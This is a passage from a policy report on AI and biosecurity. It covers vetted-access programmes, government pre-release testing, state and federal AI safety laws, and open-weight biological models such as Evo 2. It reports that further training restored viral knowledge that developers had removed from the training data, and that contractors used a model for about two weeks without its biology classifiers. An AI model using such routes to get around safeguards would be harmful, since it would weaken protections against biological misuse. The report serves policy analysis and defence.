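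In each programme, the developer decides whom to trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI companies can "piggyback" on the rules drug companies already follow for handling dangerous material. That would bring in an established safety culture, but those rules govern physical samples, and a design can be sent elsewhere as a computer file.

Checks on identity and affiliation should work best against lone individuals, who have no institution to vouch for them. They are less useful against a state programme that employs genuine scientists at established institutes. The researchers in Anthropic's September cases might have passed a check of their scientific credentials, in which case the company would have had to reject them because of where they worked. Anthropic nonetheless concluded from those cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the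 most advanced biological abilities. The alternatives are worse, since a filter alone must either block drug researchers or admit people designing toxins.

Developers also have to enforce their limits on access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, but its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors' activity for several weeks.

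### Company support for biodefence

Developers also offer their models to people who work on defences against biological attacks. The best-documented effort is OpenAI's, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI gives approved teams access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their tools. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says that API use is free and lists the kinds of work supported, including outbreak modelling, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

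One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is testing GPT-Rosalind in systems that screen DNA orders by what a sequence does, which could help detect new designs that resemble no known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining whether OpenAI's tools can help its scientists choose better candidates for countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster. Most of this work is still being tested or planned, so there are few results to judge.

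OpenAI presents these projects as part of a wider plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, to detect threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster. The reasoning is that if AI helps both attackers and defenders, defenders should get the best models first. This advantage may be brief, because competitors catch up and defenders need time to turn a model's suggestion into a working test or vaccine.

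The largest pledges with a published value are to Britain. The British government is setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation, with £100 million of public money. According to a government text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, two American companies are to contribute up to £200 million more. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to offer vetted access to its models, but its contribution has no stated value in the text.

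The laboratory can't use the credits to pay staff or buy equipment, and a company that values credits at its own prices may spend much less than the headline sum to supply them. The credits could still be valuable if computing is the scientists' main constraint. The pledges may also tie the laboratory to the products of companies whose risks it will study.

American institutions receive similar help through Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI did not give the help a dollar value when it announced the programme, so it is unclear whether Livermore and the Applied Physics Laboratory are getting as much as their British counterparts or far less.

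## Government testing of AI models for biological risk

The US government checks developers' own test results mainly through a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI still continued to test the most advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

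The office has since changed its name again. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Agreements with developers and help from other agencies

The centre tests American models before release only if their developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Meta was not among the five.

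Under these agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks for AI and National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who give feedback on the tests and may take part in them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre's leading role to unclassified evaluations and lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies among its partners. The agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

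Access to classified information is especially useful when testing models in biology. A civilian tester working from published papers can establish that a model is good at biology. But judging whether its advice would solve a problem that has held up a real weapons programme requires knowledge of such programmes, much of which is classified.

The government has published little about what the agencies contribute, with one exception in cybersecurity. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts at hacking tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. A test for biological risk would presumably use weapons specialists in the same way.

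### One test from access to report

The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and described the work in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before the release. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the test itself, such as a confusing prompt. They fixed the faults, ran the full tests and checked the results again. The preparation helps because the testers had only a short time to learn how to get the most out of the model, while users have months.

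For biology, the American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark with 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. The questions concern practical research tasks, such as interpreting a DNA sequence or reading a table in a scientific paper. The institute chose it over tests of textbook knowledge because models already roughly matched experts on many of those tests, so a higher score would have meant little. LAB-Bench also had a human baseline, based on answers from biologists with doctoral-level expertise.

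The model answered some questions unaided and worked as an agent on others. For those, software gave the model the question and a list of tools, ran the command the model proposed on an isolated computer, and returned the output so that the model could choose its next step.

Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and also beat the OpenAI and Anthropic models it was compared with. Testing it without tools would therefore have badly underestimated its ability on those questions.

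Like the VCT, LAB-Bench does not measure uplift. It also covers skills that any biologist needs, so a high score does not show that a model can help with a weapon. US AISI and UK AISI said that they had spent much less on running the models than it would cost to hire a person to do the tasks, so a user with more time and money might get better results.

According to NIST, the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They published the technical report four weeks after the release, but the British institute chose not to publish its biological findings. Both institutes cautioned against treating the results as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release. The test was advisory, and Anthropic made the release decision.

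### What the public can see

The o1 test followed in December 2024, using an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again used LAB-Bench for the American biology tests. The model had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff built workarounds but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not released. NIST did not say how many covered biology or what they found. CAISI appears to have published no biological scores newer than those from the 2024 tests. Those tests predate o3, the model that outscored most virologists on the VCT, and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

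CAISI has also assessed Chinese open-weight models. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and a later one covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre doesn't need an agreement to test such models, because anyone can download them, but it usually has to wait until they are public.

In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. The halt seems to have been partial, since the GLM-5.2 assessment is on the centre's website and NIST has issued a guide under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In August,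 members of Congress began asking why the reports on models had stopped.

Some secrecy about biological tests is sensible, because a detailed list of the steps a model handles well would help an attacker choose between models. But the government could publish which models it has tested, in general terms how it tested them, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company's claim about its own model agrees with what the government found.

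### Who can delay a release

The centre has no legal power to hold back a model. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a worrying result can add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead with it.

Executive Order 14409 comes closer to a waiting period, but it covers only hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials set a classified threshold for a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets it. If a model does, the government asks participating developers for early access of up to 30 days. Developers choose whether to participate.

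The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). No public information suggests that a model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary hacking skills would go through the same procedure.

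### A small office with no permanent head

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). A single laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost nearly a fifth of that, which is probably one reason the published biological tests consist of questions on a computer. CSIS warned that the administration's proposed cuts to NIST and CAISI threatened expertise that the AI Action Plan depends on. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and responsibility.

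The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures, but no current headcount appears to be public. In April 2026, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

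The centre also had no permanent basis in law when Tom's Hardware reported on it in May 2026. Lawmakers had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed. Until Congress acts, an administration can rename the centre, change its duties or move its staff largely as it likes.

Days after the White House accord of 29 September, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with three other officials, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

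On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the heads of OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

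Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Both could happen, and such interference would be hard to detect without published results. The accord also makes the centre's purpose less clear. If each company hires its own outside auditor, as the signatories promised, the government has to decide whether to check the auditors' work, repeat it or concentrate on the classified questions that private firms cannot examine.

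### What should follow an alarming result

Suppose the centre tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off and finds that it can guide a beginner through an experimental problem that used to require an expert. Under the present arrangement, staff would tell the developer, which would then apply its own framework. Specialists in other agencies could learn of the result through TRAINS. The government has not published any commitment about how it would respond.

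Raj Panjabi, the top White House biosecurity official under Biden, thinks officials should decide in advance what evidence would make them act. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. His team had already agreed to act if there was sustained transmission from person to person. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and decided not to wake the president.

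He proposes three triggers for AI, each with a matching measure:

| Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways of tracing designs |
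| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory, expand screening |

Panjabi deliberately leaves out cases where a model only answers a dangerous question. This is a good choice because expert-level answers translated poorly into laboratory success in the Active Site trial. His triggers concern people and physical work, where the remaining barriers are.

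But the measures mostly help officials notice a trigger, so they would have to be in place beforehand. Officials need watermarks to recognise that a sequence came from an AI model, and independent testers to find out what a novice can do with such a model. In the bird flu case, reaching the trigger would have released money for vaccines. None of the three pairings includes a comparable response, such as delaying a model's release or restricting it to vetted users.

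The first trigger also needs a comparison group. A few novices with AI completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but about as many did so without it.

One argument for keeping the system voluntary is speed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier this year, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. Fixed rules can also go out of date. A threshold based on LAB-Bench scores would have looked strict in 2024 but might now cover every leading model, including those with strong safeguards.

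Voluntary testing may also give testers better access. Developers hand over models without safeguards partly because the results cannot be used against release. If the results could block release, companies might share less or later. The tests are also immature, as the institutes acknowledge in their disclaimers, so an automatic penalty based on them could stop a harmless product or give false confidence in a dangerous one.

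These are good arguments against attaching an automatic ban to a test score, but weaker ones against deciding in advance who must meet, how quickly, and what they may do. For instance, the government and developers could agree that a specified biological finding leads to a second test by a different team, a short pause in the release during that test, and a written decision. Officials could update the tests each year without renegotiating the rest of the agreement. The cyber framework already combines a threshold set in advance with voluntary participation, so the administration evidently considers the two compatible.

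The Federation of American Scientists objects that under that framework the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no outsider to catch mistakes. Officials would have to avoid this fault if they extended the framework to biology. The federation recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres it names specialise in computing and security, so a biological version would need others with laboratory expertise.

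Agreements with American companies would help little with a model like GLM-5.2. People would already have copies by the time the centre found something alarming, so the government could only strengthen later barriers, such as DNA screening and outbreak detection.

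## State laws and federal bills on AI developers

Since January 2026, California has been able to punish AI companies for breaking their own safety promises, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The federal testing centre can warn a developer about a dangerous model but has no such power to punish.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis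 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon.

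The laws' threshold of fifty people is far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands. But the laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Olvera argues that the instructions for most relevant techniques have been in print for decades. If so, a company could claim that its model only repeats them. That defence would be weaker if the model had worked out why a particular user's experiment failed, since no publication contains that diagnosis.

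The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they generally exclude specialised biological models. The full requirements apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of these models must still publish basic information and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

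| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Company registration on 1 January 2027, framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
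| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send state officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

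The laws let each company decide what to promise. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 allows such a change if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Fines for breaking promises may discourage companies from making firm ones, because vague promises are harder to break.

The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

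### Who checks compliance

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman similarly finds that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework.

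Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict their notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

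The audit is better than self-assessment, but the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its framework. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the biological threshold is sensible.

### If a released model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose all three laws are fully in force, and on 1 May 2028 a large developer discovers that a model it has released gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its earlier tests missed this, and there is no sign that anyone has misused the model.

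The developer does not have to report the discovery to any of the three states as a critical safety incident, because that term does not cover a dangerous ability that nobody has used. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer still has several duties:

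- It must take whatever steps its own framework requires for a model at that threshold, by whatever deadline the framework sets.
- It must not make materially false statements about the risk, so it cannot keep assuring the public that the model lacks the ability.
- If it releases a substantially modified version, it must publish a new report, including a summary of its risk assessment, no later than the release.
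- In Illinois, its next annual audit must cover whether it followed the framework.

Employees responsible for these risks could also report the finding to the attorney general in California or Illinois, where the law protects them from retaliation if they reasonably believe the danger is specific and substantial.

Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 June the developer learns that someone used the model to help carry out a biological attack that seriously injured more than 50 people. This is a critical safety incident. If the disease is still spreading and threatens more lives, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, by 9 a.m. on 2 June. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on 4 June, and its report to California by 16 June. If the police had stopped the plot before anyone was hurt, the laws would probably not require an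 incident report.

For biosecurity, this is the most serious gap in the three laws, because officials could do more with a warning before an attack. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require reporting of AI abilities that could materially speed up the development of biological weapons by helping people who would otherwise lack the means. Such a duty might discourage companies from looking hard for these abilities. It would also require a judgement about how much a model helps such people, and the evidence on that is thin. But officials would hear about the case in this example a month earlier.

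### Federal bills as the 119th Congress closes

Congress has enacted no broad law on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service lists three Senate bills that touch on AI and biology:

- S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against its unintended use to develop chemical, biological and other threats.
- S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for preparing biological datasets for AI models.
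- S. 4363 concerns the next assessment of biological threats, which could cover the risks of engineering biology.

On 16 November 2026, the research service still described these as proposals that the next Congress might consider.

The most detailed proposal for regulating developers is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion as the states. However, its biological test is whether the model provides assistance "that is not publicly available", so the help would not have to be expert-level.

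The bill would also cover some companies that the states treat as small. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A well-funded young company with few sales could therefore qualify. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would face continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations.

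According to a summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. In the example above, the secretary could act in May if the danger seemed imminent and someone had told the government about it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which lapsed bills to revive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would expand incident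 reporting, but Trahan has not released its full text.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. Three 2026 articles cover the main attempts to do this for AI: Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

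| Date | Attempt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling on the administration's power to override these laws |
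| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted one |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill with a three-year override | Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act | Still a proposal |
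| July 2026 | Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | In committee, while Trahan proposes letting stricter state laws stand |

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The three laws remain in place for now. The administration has had more success against bills that have not yet passed. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill imposing similar duties, and the bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

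Trahan's proposal, known as floor preemption, would make federal law the minimum standard for states. This would be simple to apply to fines, but harder when a state law is stricter than federal law on audits and weaker on reporting, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

The sponsor of the Utah bill, Republican Doug Fiefia, opposes broad preemption and told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A pandemic is one of the clearest examples of such a risk, so the argument for a national rule is stronger in biosecurity than in most areas of AI policy. That argument does not justify Congress blocking state rules before it has passed its own.

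### The companies' proposals and their critics

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed national rules that would require developers to test for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI, and automated research and development, and to reduce any catastrophic risks they find. The Congressional Research Service notes that a second part of the proposal deals with preparing society for threats that get past the developers, particularly biological and cyber ones. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules.

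Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also favours a consistent national standard. He warns that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some to withdraw services from certain states. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

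The concern about small firms is reasonable for state AI laws in general, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025. It is much weaker for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which share most of their definitions and impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Audits could become a burden if legislators required them of much smaller developers.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This worry has some basis, because California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to continue what they were doing. A new competitor would have to build the same system from scratch once it grew large enough. But the current size limits exempt small rivals from most of the work, so for now the greater danger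 is that large companies will keep the standards weak. Developers would find it harder to exploit licensed assessors and emergency powers, as in the FRONTIER Act, at least if the assessors are independent of the companies that pay them.

### Who should pay for the harm

New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of their acts, and only the attorney general can seek fines under California's law. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so victims of a biological attack could still try to sue a developer for negligence. New York's act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, most likely the attacker in such a case.

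Some groups want Congress to go further. Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The argument for liability is that a $1 million fine is small compared with the damage an outbreak could do, and that the prospect of paying for that damage would give a company reason to do more than the minimum. A published framework could also help victims, because a developer that had broken its own promises would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

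Proving that an attack succeeded because of a model's help would be difficult. Even a controlled trial like Active Site's could not settle whether AI helped novices, and a court would have evidence about only one attacker, perhaps including some chat records. Liability is also less effective in the worst cases, since no company could pay for a pandemic ten times the size of COVID-19. Fear of lawsuits could also lead developers to block more legitimate biology requests.

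The auditors' liability is also disputed. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to be audited twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability. Without some protection, few firms may be willing to vouch for a model that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. But complete protection would remove one of their main reasons to be thorough, a particular concern when the developer is their client.

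## Specialised biological models and open-weight models

Lawmakers wrote the state laws for large companies with general-purpose models, and most of the safeguards described so far work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Neither suits Evo 2, a specialised biological model that the Arc Institute built with university and industry partners. Anyone can download its parameters, code and training data.

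Developers of open-weight chatbots may be large enough for the laws to apply, but once people have copies of a model, its developer can't see their questions, block an answer or withdraw the model.

### The computing threshold

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold lapsed when Trump revoked the order, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois contain only the higher one.

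A common way to estimate the operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of training tokens (units of data), and then by six. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives both numbers for the two sizes of Evo 2, for which a token is one letter of DNA. For comparison, the table includes a smaller protein model from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

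| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, large | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times the limit | 2.2% of the limit |
| Evo 2, small | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Almost exactly at the limit | 0.1% |
| Protein model | 3 billion | 315 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 6% of the limit | 0.006% |

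The larger Evo 2 model would need about 45 times as much training compute to reach the limit in the state laws. The old federal rule did not cover it either, because Trump had revoked the order 30 days before the developers announced the model on 19 February 2025.

Lowering the threshold in the state laws would not be enough to cover such models, because the laws also leave out specialised models and place their main duties on companies far richer than most research institutes.

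The computing power used to train a biological model is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that tools built for one purpose still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. A limit of 10^23 operations would therefore cover Evo 2 but could miss a smaller tool that is better at a dangerous task.

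The alternative is to judge tools by what they can do. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

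### Models that cannot refuse

Epoch AI's database contains 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Developers published the parameters of about 23 per cent of these models and the code needed to run 58 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent are available only through an interface that the developer controls.

Almost all the leading language models in the database have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI relied mainly on AI to read the papers and it may have missed some safeguards. Staff checked every safeguard the AI reported. Many of the unprotected tools are narrow, and CSIS accepts that these don't all need the controls appropriate for a model like Evo 2.

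Neglect is only part of the explanation. A chatbot receives requests in words, so its developer can train it to recognise a dangerous purpose, but a biological model typically receives a sequence and returns another sequence or a score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that these models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request". Any protection has to come from controlling what the model learns, who can obtain it, and what happens when someone tries to make its designs.

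AI agents can operate specialised biological tools for a user. If the agent is a hosted model, its developer can still filter the conversation and monitor the account, but no company sees any of the work when a user runs an open-weight model and a downloaded biological tool on their own computers.

### AI-designed viruses that worked

Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford have produced the best evidence so far that a biological model can design a working virus. They used versions of the Evo models to write complete new genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, starting from ΦX174, an *E. coli* virus with a tiny genome that biologists have studied for decades. They first described the new viruses in a preprint in September 2025 and then reported them in *Science* in 2026.

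The researchers tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced viruses that could infect and kill the bacteria. Some of these outgrew ΦX174 in competition. A mixture of them also killed strains of *E. coli* that resist ΦX174, which is encouraging for doctors who hope to use such viruses to treat infections when antibiotics fail.

According to CSIS, the National Academies concluded in March 2025, a few months before the experiment, that biological design tools could design simpler structures, such as molecules, but not self-replicating pathogens. Part of that conclusion is now out of date, because the new viruses do replicate, though only in bacteria. The Academies were doubtful mainly because there was too little suitable data on viruses, and this still seems to be true for viruses that infect people. In spring 2026, NTI found that biological models still struggled to predict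 the effects of viral mutations, and the experts it consulted saw steady refinement but no fundamental shift.

About 95 per cent of the designs failed. This failure rate hardly mattered because researchers can test hundreds of harmless viruses on *E. coli* quickly and cheaply. Testing hundreds of human viruses would be slow and dangerous, and success in a dish would not show that a virus could make a person ill. A pandemic virus also has to survive the immune system and spread from one person to another, which the experiment did not examine. The team had a well-understood natural virus to copy and specialists to do the work.

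If someone tried to design a human virus this way, federal research policy would restrict only the laboratory work, because it exempts work done purely on a computer.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers tried to prevent this kind of misuse by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's predictions about proteins from human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and that when they tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. They warned that further training might undo the protection.

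CSIS reports an earlier case involving the first Evo model, whose developers had left the same viruses out of its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. They used a benign family, but nothing in the model would have stopped them from choosing another.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested how well the smaller Evo 2 model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. On a scale from 0 (no relation to laboratory results) to 1 (perfect agreement), its score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after further training, close to the score of a model whose developers had never removed viral data. They also found that Evo 2 already contained some useful information about viruses before the extra training.

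A score of 0.164 is still low. Restoring the missing information brought Evo 2 close to a comparable model, but neither was good at the task. The researchers also could not tell how Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had kept the viral data.

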